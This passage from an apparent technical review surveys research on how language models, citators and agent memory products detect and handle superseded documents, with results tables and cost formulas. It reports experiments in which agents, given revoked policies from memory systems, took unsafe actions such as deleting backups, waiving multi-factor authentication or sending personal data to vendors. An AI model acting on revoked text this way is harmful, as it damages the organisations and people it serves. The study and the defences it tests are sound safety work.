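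These results are better evidence about the models, all from 2024, than about dates. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the outdated passages in HoH are older than the correct one. Choosing the newest passage would therefore have been enough, but the models often failed to do it.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each showing when an editor had revised it and when someone had collected the copy. The collection date has no bearing on which version is current, just as uploading an old policy to a new platform doesn't make the policy current. Each question asked about a particular day. When the researchers moved that day's date from the newer version's collection field to the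 older version's, correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five models that anyone can download, including Qwen2.5 72B. An instruction to ignore the collection date made little difference. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at identifying which date matters.

On a smaller set of 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points. When set to reason at length, both also correctly answered every question about 128 invented records, such as one about a company that moves its headquarters. Oh and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because users can't switch it off in either model. A model this good would probably choose correctly between the shop's two policies if it saw both with their dates.

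But the newest version was the right one in these tests too. Hu and colleagues examined what happens when it isn't, using 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from 2026, answered 70.8% correctly when it received only the pages it needed. Adding outdated pages lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points. The loss grew to 15.3 points when some of the added pages answered a slightly different question and were often newer than the right one. It reached 27.8 points when the mix also included old pages with a recent date and pages with invented facts. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 8.3 points with the newer irrelevant pages, but 27.1 with the last mix. The shop's unapproved gift-card draft presents a similar problem, since it is newer than the rule but doesn't change it.

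Dates also can't show whether a newer document replaces an older one or only adds to it. If the shop publishes a notice about returning shoes, the notice may replace the whole returns policy or add a paragraph to it, and the dates would be the same either way. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, because their publisher records whether each new standard replaces an older one or only updates it. The models had to check answers that cited the older standard. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

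| Model | Replaced standards it caught, of 48 | Updated standards it wrongly called replaced, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 |

The models did well given that they had to infer the replacement, but every false alarm involved two standards with nearly identical titles. Shah and colleagues suspect that the models treat close resemblance as a sign of replacement. When the researchers added a line from the publisher's record giving the older standard's status, all three models caught all 48. The false alarms disappeared for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and fell to four for Claude.

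### When only the old document reaches the model

A search doesn't always find the newer version. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over old and new Wikipedia pages, and it returned the current page among its first five results for 87% of questions. Favouring recent pages cut the share of questions with an outdated page in the results from 88% to 50%, but also cut the share with the current page to 70%.

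An outdated page causes many wrong answers when there is no newer one beside it. Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly 83% of the time when given one outdated and one irrelevant passage. With no documents, it answered wrongly 29% of the time, because it usually expressed uncertainty instead.

Ahmed and colleagues studied this situation using 317 reversals, cases where an official source once supported one answer and a later source supports another. They took 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms. In one medical case, the standard advice used to be routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally. For each reversal, they wrote a short outdated document and a matching current one, each giving a year and a recommendation.

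Models need outside documents for questions about recent medical reversals. Without them, twelve models correctly answered nearly every question about reversals from years before their training, but their accuracy on recent ones ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

The study uses two measures. The first, P, is how often an outdated document overturns an answer that the model had right:

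P = (answers that become wrong with the outdated document) / (answers that were right without it).

The second, G, is how far a model's reliance on a document falls once the document no longer applies:

G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after its supersession).

G is 0 for a model that always follows the document and 1 for a model that follows it only until it no longer applies.

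On medical questions, a plainly presented outdated document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's 51. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

With the instruction, results varied widely by subject. Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct answers in medicine but 17% in software. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, probably also with the instruction. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

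A model told to follow a document may only be obeying, so the 30% and 37% are the better estimate of the models' own judgement. But companies have good reason to give such instructions, since they want the agent to apply their policy and not its own guess. The instruction also works as intended when the document is current. Six Qwen and Llama models followed whichever medical document they received, and with the matching up-to-date one, each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly.

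### The same document on two dates

So far, the current and outdated documents recommended different things, so their content could have affected how readily a model followed each. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment, using 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the old document twice, with the same question and the same two possible answers. Only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering changed, from before the reversal to after it.

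In one version, the prompt gave only dates. In the other two it also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. This explicit statement is a *validity boundary*. The values of G were:

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
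| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one for 6 of the 50 documents, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for 7. With a boundary, Qwen switched for all 50, whether the boundary was given as a sentence or a table. Llama switched for 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The two small models improved much less, so a designer who uses a small model can't assume it will act on a boundary.

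A document from 2015 and a question from 2026 don't show whether the recommendation changed in between. Unless a model learned of the change in training, it lacks the information it needs, so the low scores in the first column don't mean that the large models misread the dates. The boundary gives the date the recommendation ended, and the model then only has to compare two dates. Somebody must first do the harder work of finding that date.

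Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the date affects the answer. A language model represents each part of the prompt as a list of numbers, which it recalculates layer by layer. They took two prompts that differed only in the question's date, so that the document was still valid in one and had lapsed in the other. They then copied the numbers at the question's date from the first prompt into the second. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by about as much as changing the date itself would have. Copying the numbers at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

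That result is unsurprising, because the copying happened at the first layer and so was nearly the same as retyping the date. In later layers, the researchers identified attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the prompt, that helped carry the effect to the answer. The same heads were active when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold. The models therefore seem to detect stale sources with a general mechanism for comparing two values, and a prompt with only the document's year lacks one of them. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and at most 20 documents per model, all chosen because the model had switched correctly on them.

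Dates helped somewhat when they were used to rank documents before the model saw them. In a further test, the index held one current and two outdated documents for each question, and a fixed formula reordered the search results by similarity, year and any wording that signalled a replacement. With correct dates, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but 53% to 61% of answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point improvement to a 1.1-point worsening. With wrong dates, the formula never selected the current document. A stricter recency rule did better in an easier trial with correct dates, cutting GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none.

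### Boundaries that are missing, scattered or wrong

Retrieval researchers can fairly reply that the text in most collections rarely states validity periods, as *post-graph-rag* (2026) notes. The system it describes is designed to store these periods, but because they are so often missing, it falls back on document order and treats a later statement as superseding an earlier one on the same point. This is close to the retrieval view, except that the system keeps the superseded statement and marks it.

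The document that amends an official rule, rather than the rule itself, often states when the old version stops applying. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, where an amendment states what it replaces and from when. They gave nine models the documents needed for each question. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score across eight kinds of task, at 68.5%. It correctly answered 86.6% of questions about a single named rule, but only 75.3% of those where it had to find the version in force on a given date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.0% and 64.1% on the same two tasks. When the question included a confident statement of the wrong version, no model answered more than 27.6% correctly.

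These documents are difficult partly because they mix Bangla and English, contain long tables and use two calendars. But the contrast with the 47 to 50 correct switches out of 50 suggests that where a date boundary appears also matters. A model that reads "no longer applies after 31 March" beside the old returns policy has only one comparison to make. If the date is in another document, the model must first find the amendment and connect it to the right paragraph, which a citator's editors do in advance.

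An incomplete record of boundaries can also do harm. Shah and colleagues deleted half the replacements from the publisher's record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these 24 from the texts and dates alone, but it caught only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. A warning that the record might omit some replacements brought the three models back to 22, 23 and 17 respectively, but most of the false alarms about updated standards also returned. If a shop records when some policies ended but forgets others, its agent could therefore handle the forgotten ones worse than if it had seen only texts and dates.

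### What would vindicate dates alone

Dates alone would be enough only if current models did as well with publication dates as they do with correct validity boundaries, on a library like a real company's. Such a library contains new policies that replace old ones, notices that change one paragraph, unapproved drafts, policies that take effect next month, and old rules that nobody has changed. The models would have to reject superseded rules without rejecting old ones that still apply. On the 50 documents, G with dates alone would have to rise from 0.14 or less to about 1.

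Ahmed and colleagues ran that test only on models from 2024. Oh and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent for late 2026, on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they kept the date of the question fixed and supplied both versions of each page. A newer model might well score higher on the 50 documents only because its training covered the reversals. A fair test would therefore use changes made after the model was trained, or invented policies.

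No model could tell from the old document alone that a policy has been withdrawn, because withdrawal changes neither the document's text nor its publication date. Dates could be enough only where every change produces a new dated document and the search always finds it.

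## How reliably people, rules and models recognise that a source has been superseded

Dates can't show that a shop has withdrawn its returns policy, so a person or program has to notice the change and record it. Legal publishers employ editors to do this for court decisions. Language models might do it for less money, software can apply a fixed rule to each new document, and the issuer of a policy can announce the change. Any of these methods can miss a real change or wrongly report that a source has been superseded. *Recall* is the share of real changes that a method finds, and *precision* is the share of the changes it reports that are real.

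### Professional editors

Several American citators cover the same court decisions, so a researcher can compare their labels. Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, did this in 2018 for *Shepard's*, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Filevine, which sells a competing citator, describes his sample in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). He took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984 and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one citator had marked as negative. He then read the later opinions and judged for himself how each one treated the earlier decision.

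All three citators marked the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 cases, and they agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40. By Hellyer's reading, *Shepard's* failed 33% of the time, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). A citator failed if it left out the later opinion, labelled it positive or neutral, or chose the wrong negative label.

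Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for the law journal Jotwell, notes that the omissions concerned unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. The citators were less reliable at identifying what a later opinion had done to the earlier one. Every citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the Supreme Court had overruled, and one mislabelled three.

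The true failure rates could be higher than these figures, because the sample leaves out any negative treatment that all three citators missed. The sample also doesn't show how often a case without a flag is bad law, which is what a lawyer most needs to know. The decisions come from one court in one month, and later courts had 34 years to cite them. Most of the negative treatment was mild. Of the 239 citations that other researchers reused, 132 had the label "distinguished by", and only 30 belonged to the group that ends a decision's authority. The failure rates of about a third for *Shepard's* and KeyCite therefore can't be used as the rate at which they miss overrulings. False alarms were rarer than misses, since only 10 of the 239 citations turned out to be neutral.

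The publishers disputed some of Hellyer's judgments. He replied that almost 90% of the labels also conflicted with another citator's label.

Kirschenfeld tested whether citator editors describe later opinions more accurately when they have a fixed list of defined phrases, which *Shepard's* has and KeyCite doesn't. He started with 116 cases, most of which had a yellow KeyCite flag. For 31 of them, both citators listed the same later opinion as the most negative, and in 17 of these they described it differently. Kirschenfeld read the 17 opinions and found the *Shepard's* phrase accurate in 11 and the KeyCite phrase accurate in 9. He accepts that a difference of two cases is too small to settle the question. He also had to write most of the definitions for KeyCite's phrases himself.

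A fixed list makes labels easier to act on, because a designer can specify what an agent should do about each of a few labels but would struggle to do so for dozens. Three phrases covered 55 of the 57 cases to which *Shepard's* gave a yellow or orange signal. KeyCite used 57 different phrases, though on a larger set of 227 yellow-flag cases.

Later comparisons come from companies with a product to sell, and they don't repeat Hellyer's test of accuracy. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* measures how much analysis each service provides. John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, looked up one case and found 28 negative treatments on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with about 41% overlap. His result fits Hellyer's finding that citators disagree, but a single case can't show which is right.

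### Language models reading court decisions

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled its own earlier decision. They gave the models the full text of each overruling opinion (median length 17,607 words) and set three tasks: name every case that the opinion overruled, say whether it overruled a particular case, and say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

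| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed a real overruling | Rejected the impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

When an opinion overruled two cases, models often named only one. They also named cases that the opinion merely mentioned or that did not appear in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925 when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled. Older opinions were harder for the models. GPT-5 named every overruled case for 82% of the pairs since 1954, but for only 35% of the 17 pairs from before 1882.

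Although GPT-5 looks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the middle column, it denied a real overruling 55 times, compared with 5 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 131 times. If the designer sends every "unknown" to an editor, the system would miss far fewer overrulings with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the editor would have much more work.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often models raise false alarms in realistic conditions. Every pair in the second task was a real overruling, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In the third task, a model could find the answer by comparing two years.

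*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test by the Free Law Project, a non-profit that is building an open citator. The test used about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, only 149 of which a later opinion had overruled. Software found each place where the later opinion cited the earlier one and gave the model the six sentences on either side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a recall of over 90%. This is better than GPT-5's result on full opinions, perhaps because the software had already found the relevant passage. Its precision was no higher than 80%, so at least one in five of the opinions it flagged had not been overruled.

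Precision would be much lower on ordinary citations, because overrulings are rarer there than in the test. If π is the share of citations that overrule, r is the recall, and f is the share of harmless citations that set off an alarm, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If the model had a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, which are consistent with the published scores, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the citations that did not overrule the case they cited. Suppose that one citation in a hundred overrules the case it cites. Among 10,000 citations, the model would then find 90 of the 100 overrulings and raise about 500 false alarms, so its precision would be about 15%.

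Courts also criticise and limit decisions without overruling them. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested how well four models could classify the way a later court had treated a decision, using 239 of Hellyer's citations and his corrected labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, choosing an acceptable one 79.1% of the time. With the citators' more detailed labels, GPT-5-mini did best at 67.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 citations that ended a decision's authority or reported that it had ended, and wrongly put about four others in that category.

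Demir and Canbaz also scored how serious each mistake was, on a scale from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for a decision that has lost its authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels were off by 0.39 steps on average. About a fifth of them were wrong, so the wrong ones were off by nearly two steps on average. In one case, a court corrected a claimant who had read too much into an earlier decision, and the model mislabelled this as the court limiting the decision. Some other mistakes were defensible. When one court described a rule as producing "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it, the model labelled this "criticized or questioned" instead of "limited or distinguished".

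The models' error rate of a fifth is lower than the third that Hellyer found for *Shepard's*, but the models had an easier task. They received the later opinion and the name of the earlier case, while a citator first has to find the citation among everything that courts publish. Demir and Canbaz say in one place that the models received only the relevant paragraphs and in another that they received the whole opinion, so it is unclear how much text the models had to search.

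All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but newer models may still trust official-looking text too readily. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal documents with altered dates, scope or relationships, and told them they could disregard misleading context. The models often relied on the altered text anyway, and larger models were more prone to this. A model that checks for superseded rules should therefore read the issuer's own text, because a wiki summary may have the date wrong.

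### Fixed rules

An early version of Bad Law Bot, a citator from the legal research company Fastcase, used a simple automatic search for the standard phrases lawyers use to report negative treatment, such as "overruled by". Kirschenfeld reports that Fastcase's staff checked 3,800 of the cases it had marked as negative against KeyCite, which had a red flag on 91% of them, a yellow flag on 6% and no flag on 3%. By KeyCite's standard, such a search raises few false alarms. But it can't find a change that nobody has described in those phrases, and these figures don't show how many it missed.

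Company policies and software settings often change without any such phrase. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) presents MemStrata, an agent memory that detects changes by comparing values. Like the filter in Re3, it uses a language model to rewrite each statement as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the shop's return period, is, 30 days). Unlike that filter, it compares values when a statement is stored. Software looks for a current record with the same subject and relation. If that record has a different object, the software closes it, links it to the new one and leaves it out of future searches. If the object is the same, the software treats the statement as a repeat. If there is no matching record, it stores the statement as a new fact.

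The comparison needs neither a language model nor a similarity score. Yadav avoids similarity scores because they don't distinguish contradictions from repetitions. In a sample of 98 pairs, statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.81, and statements that repeated it averaged 0.80.

Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 pairs of old and new facts about software. When a small model had to answer every question, it gave the old value this often:

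| What had changed | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Names of functions and similar details of code | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 35% | 0% |
| Version numbers | 15% | 0% |
| Web addresses and parameters of a programming interface | 35% | 0% |

With ordinary retrieval, a model that could decline to answer gave the old value 5% to 30% of the time, but it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Removing the step that closes old records reduced MemStrata's average accuracy from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary retrieval.

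However, the test favoured the rule, because the statements in each pair differed only in their value and the one stored later was always right. Ordinary retrieval ignored that order, so the model had little evidence of which statement was current. A stronger baseline would have given the model the time each statement was stored, since dates helped a model so much in Murshed's test.

For the shop, the rule works well when the policy changes from "The return period is 30 days" to "The return period is 60 days". Both statements have the same subject and relation, so the software closes the 30-day record. Other statements cause trouble:

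| New statement | What the software would probably do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The return period for shoes is 14 days" | Treat the return period for shoes as a new subject and store a new fact | The 60-day record stays, with no sign that it has an exception |
| "We no longer accept returns" | Find no new value to compare, and leave the decision to a language model | Depends on the model |
| An intern writes, "The return period is 90 days" | Close the 60-day record | False alarm |
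| Someone uploads the old 30-day policy again | Close the 60-day record | False alarm |

The statement about shoes narrows the policy without contradicting it. If the agent later retrieves only the general rule, it will promise 60 days to a customer who bought boots. If the language model drops the words "for shoes" when rewriting the statement, the damage is greater, because the subject then matches the general rule and the software replaces 60 days with 14 for everything the shop sells.

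The language model's rewriting also causes the method to fail on ordinary prose. On one set of template sentences, MemStrata matched and closed the old record about 97% of the time. When Yadav put the changed fact into free-running text, the rewriting worked in only about 44% of cases. MemStrata then scored 0.62, while ordinary retrieval with a reranking model scored 0.74. Yadav excluded this test from the main results as a flawed measure, but company emails and meeting notes look much more like free-running text than templates.

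The false alarms in the table have a different cause. The rule accepts the last statement to enter the memory without checking who wrote it or when it takes effect. A designer can add both checks, so that only a statement from the policy's owner can close a record, and only from the date that statement takes effect.

### Official acts and suspected repeals

De Martim argues that a retrieval system should not decide that a law has ended. The argument draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that a legal system changes only through its own operations, such as statutes and binding judgments. Public pressure or a change in how people use a word has no legal effect until one of these operations adopts it, so it is only evidence that a norm may have changed.

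Tacit repeal, where a new statute contradicts an old one without naming it, is a hard case for this view because no act expressly repeals the old statute. De Martim would still have the system wait for an authority to recognise the repeal, or flag it for a person. De Martim thinks legal editors or authorities should detect such conflicts, and the retrieval system should show the ones they have recorded.

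*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) presents a formal theory of precedent that can be used to calculate which cases are overruled. In this theory, a case is overruled when a court with the power to overrule it later decides a relevant case differently. The calculation also accounts for later decisions that lose their own force because they went against a binding precedent. Software could follow these definitions exactly, but someone must first decide which cases are relevant to each other, and lawyers often disagree about that.

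Evidence from France suggests that models would not resolve such disagreements. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) reports a test in which ten models decided whether a passage from a judgment applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. For every model, most false positives were passages on which the expert annotators had disagreed. If suspected repeals behave the same way, false alarms will concentrate on questions that are open among lawyers, where a better model can set out the arguments but has no authority to settle them.

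Models can still help by finding conflicts for people to examine. Filevine's citator searches for opinions with similar reasoning, even if they never cite the case in question, and language models then summarise the conflicts in a report for the lawyer. It could in principle connect a 1985 decision with a 2005 decision that contradicts but doesn't mention it, which an index built only from citations can't do. Legal Tech Monitor gives no error rates for the citator, but it reports Rizner's acknowledgement that a lawyer who checks one passage may not learn that a court reversed the decision on another point.

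A search for conflicts of this kind is compatible with de Martim's argument as long as it only flags them. The records still list the old rule as in force, with a note naming the newer document and the suspected conflict, until someone with authority decides. A company can do the same. If a new travel policy seems to contradict an old expenses policy, software can notify the person who issued both.

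Companies have an advantage over legislatures in recognising superseded sources, because they can usually ask the issuer. When the owner of the returns policy announces that 60 days replaces 30, there is very little risk of wrongly treating the 30-day rule as superseded. This approach still misses some changes, because owners forget to announce them and some agent memory products fail to record even an explicit revocation as a revocation.

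### Matching the detector to the change

| Kind of change | Most suitable detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer replaces or withdraws a whole policy | The issuer's own notice | Misses changes that nobody announces |
| One value changes in a price list or settings file | A fixed rule that compares values | Needs checks on the issuer and the effective date |
| A later document uses a standard phrase such as "replaces" | A phrase search, with a model to read the scope | Partial changes can look like complete ones |
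| A later document adds an exception or criticises a rule | A model to find the passage, and an editor to label it | Competent readers choose different labels |
| A later document contradicts a rule without naming it | A model to suggest the conflict, and a person with authority to decide | Many false alarms |

How certain a detector needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the probability that a rule really has been superseded, M the cost of following it if it has, and c the cost of asking its owner. Asking is worthwhile if

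p > c / M.

Suppose applying an outdated returns policy costs the shop $200 in refunds and complaints, and asking the policy's owner costs $5 of working time. The shop should then ask whenever p is above 2.5%, so a detector with only 15% precision is good enough. Its 590 or so alarms would cost about $2,950 to check, and the 90 real changes among them would cost $18,000 if missed.

Removing a rule automatically requires much more certainty. If F is the cost of wrongly removing a rule that is still in force, removal is better than doing nothing only if

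p > F / (M + F).

If ignoring a valid source and following an outdated one each cost $200, an agent should ignore a source flagged as superseded only when the flag is more than 50% likely to be correct. The threshold is higher for a rule that forbids deleting backups, because following an outdated prohibition wastes some storage, while ignoring a valid one can destroy the company's data. If the second mistake is a hundred times as harmful as the first, the flag must be more than 99% likely to be correct, and none of the language models tested on court decisions comes close to that precision.

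The calculation of whether to ask the owner assumes that the owner reads every alarm carefully. Someone who has just dismissed five false alarms may dismiss the sixth without reading it, so a designer should show the most likely and most serious conflicts first. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody is alerted to them. To estimate them, the shop can take fifty policy changes from past years, run the detector on the documents as they stood at the time, and count how many changes it misses.

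## Whether superseded text should reach the agent at all

Once the shop has recorded that its 60-day returns policy replaced the 30-day one, it still has to decide what to do with the old text. It can withhold the old policy, keeping it in the document store but out of the agent's search results. Alternatively, it can show the agent the policy with a label such as "replaced on 1 April", or delete it.

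Records managers in effect withhold superseded documents, while citators show them with a label. Several products that give agents long-term memory keep the old record and mark it invalid. That mark protects the agent only if the search leaves out marked records or passes the mark to the model.

### Five memory systems and nine revoked texts

Shen and colleagues tested five such products. Graphiti and Zep share an engine that stores facts as links in a graph and records the dates when each fact started and stopped being true. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, langmem is a library that updates stored memories, and cognee turns documents into a searchable graph.

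Each of the nine scenarios pairs a revoked text that permits or orders a harmful action with a current policy that forbids it. One revoked policy lets a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000, and another lets staff skip multi-factor authentication when they are in a hurry. The researchers loaded both texts into a memory system, searched it with an ordinary question, and passed the results to one of nine models, which chose a safe or an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 810 trials per configuration.

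They loaded the texts in two ways. With direct loading, they wrote both records in the system's own format, marking the old one as revoked where the format allowed this. With indirect loading, they supplied ordinary text which said that one policy had replaced the other, and the system had to work out what to revoke. The systems failed in three ways:

| Failure | Where it happened | What an application can do about it |
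|---|---|---|
| The system never records the revocation | Cognee, langmem and mem0 with indirect loading, in all nine scenarios | Look for contradictions in the texts |
| The system records the revocation but hides it from the application | Zep, which recorded it in six of nine scenarios | Look for contradictions in the texts |
| The application can see the revocation, but the search ignores it | Graphiti by default, and mem0 with its filter switched off | Add a filter |

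With direct loading, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy and mem0 left it out of its search results, so it never reached the agent. The researchers then switched off mem0's filter to measure its effect.

The remaining two configurations, Graphiti as shipped and mem0 without its filter, returned both texts and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti and 341 of 810 with mem0, or 699 of 1,620 overall (43.1%). They never took it when mem0's filter was on, using the same data.

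The rate for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Even those models would be unable to tell from two contradictory texts which one the company had revoked, although a cautious model might choose the safer action whenever policies conflict.

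The 43.1% figure applies to direct loading. With indirect loading and no defence, agents took the unsafe action in 81 of 810 trials with Graphiti and 44 with cognee, but 364 with Zep. One possible reason for the low Graphiti and cognee figures is that the supplied text mentioned the replacement, and some of that wording may have survived in the stored records.

Some of these products have changed or come in several versions. Cognee now uses a language model by default to review conflicting facts and mark them as current, superseded or conflicting. Up to version 1.6.5, users had to switch this review on. The researchers tested Zep's Community Edition, while Zep's search documentation lists filters for the dates on which facts became invalid.

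Murshed tested Graphiti separately on 150 changed facts. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as invalid, but its default search did not use these marks, and a model given the search results answered 59.3% of questions correctly. When Murshed moved the valid statements to the top of the results, the model answered 89.3% correctly.

### Instructions, output checks and filters

Shen and colleagues tried several defences on the two configurations that returned both texts:

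| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check that blocks actions contrary to current policy | 18.1% |
| A status filter, which removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction did little because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was superseded. It made no difference to GLM-5.2, and Gemma 3 27B took more unsafe actions with it than without. The output check did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment would not have.

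With the filter, the agent took no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials, which is unsurprising because the filter left it with only the policy that forbids the action. It also took none in 2,430 trials across three comparison conditions where it never saw the revoked text. Together these results show that the revoked text caused the unsafe actions, and that withholding it works when the store has marked it correctly. But the filter can't remove unmarked records, and with indirect loading Graphiti marked the revoked policy in only four of the nine scenarios.

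*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) also found that withholding superseded text keeps old values out of the prompt. It tested a store of personal facts that used a key to link the versions of each fact and retrieve only the current one. None of the 1,200 prompts contained a superseded value, compared with 70.3% when the store ignored the keys. The difference would be smaller in most real stores, because 80% of the facts in the test set were deliberately revised.

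### A rule in the prompt

In five of the nine scenarios, the agent's standing instructions also forbade the unsafe action. Agents took it in 116 of 900 trials (12.9%), compared with 583 of 720 (81.0%) in the four scenarios without such a rule. This difference does not establish that the rule prevented most of the unsafe actions, because Shen and colleagues never ran the same scenario with and without its rule. The two groups also had different policies and different choices of action, and only the scenarios with a rule included two irrelevant facts.

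Results from the individual scenarios suggest that the action involved mattered a great deal. Without a rule, agents sent personal data to outside vendors in 94.4% of trials. With a rule, they never deleted the compliance logs and waived multi-factor authentication only once in 180 trials. The researchers attribute these low rates to the models' training, which makes them refuse some actions regardless of the prompt.

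Backup deletion accounts for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions that broke a rule. The rule against it was the only one with an exception, for written approval by the chief information security officer, and the revoked text permitting it was the only one with a clause giving it precedence over other rules. Either feature could explain the high rate. Still, the results show that a prohibition in the prompt does not reliably protect against a revoked policy.

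### A guard for missing marks

An application can't filter by status if the memory system never recorded the revocation or doesn't reveal it. For these cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard, a program that inspects search results before the agent reads them. It first removes any record the store visibly marks as revoked, then checks the remaining records in pairs for contradictions.

Let W(x) be the set of content words in record x, which leaves out words such as "the" and treats "day" and "days" as the same. The guard decides that two records concern the same subject if

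|W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|) ≥ 0.45.

The guard treats two records as being on the same subject if they share at least 45% of the content words in whichever record has fewer. Records on the same subject conflict if one contains a word that a fixed list gives as the opposite of a word in the other, if both contain figures but have none in common, or if they contain different numbers of negations. When timestamps show which record is older, the guard withholds it and gives it to the application separately, with a reason. The guard stops removing conflicting records once it has withheld 60% of the requested number of results, because so many conflicts probably mean that the test is wrong.

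This test would catch the change from 30 days to 60. But if the shop later adds "The return period for shoes is 14 days", the new record shares most of its words with the general policy and has a different figure, so the guard would withhold the general policy from a customer asking about a coat. Like Re3's filter, it would also withhold the valid gift-card rule in favour of the newer, unapproved draft.

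The guard made similar errors in the tests. With indirect loading, it withheld 22 of 132 current records across all configurations and caught 8 of 18 revoked ones. It prevented every unsafe action with mem0, where agents using the status filter had taken 5 in one configuration and 24 in the other. With Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315, because Zep had split policies into several facts and revoked only some of them. Unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 with cognee and from 81 to 83 with Graphiti.

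When records had no timestamps, an early version of the guard treated their order in the search results as their order in time. Search results are ordered by relevance, and the revoked policy usually came first, so the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one. On one memory system, this raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both records if it can't establish which is older, and reports the conflict to the application.

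### Why deletion is harder to defend

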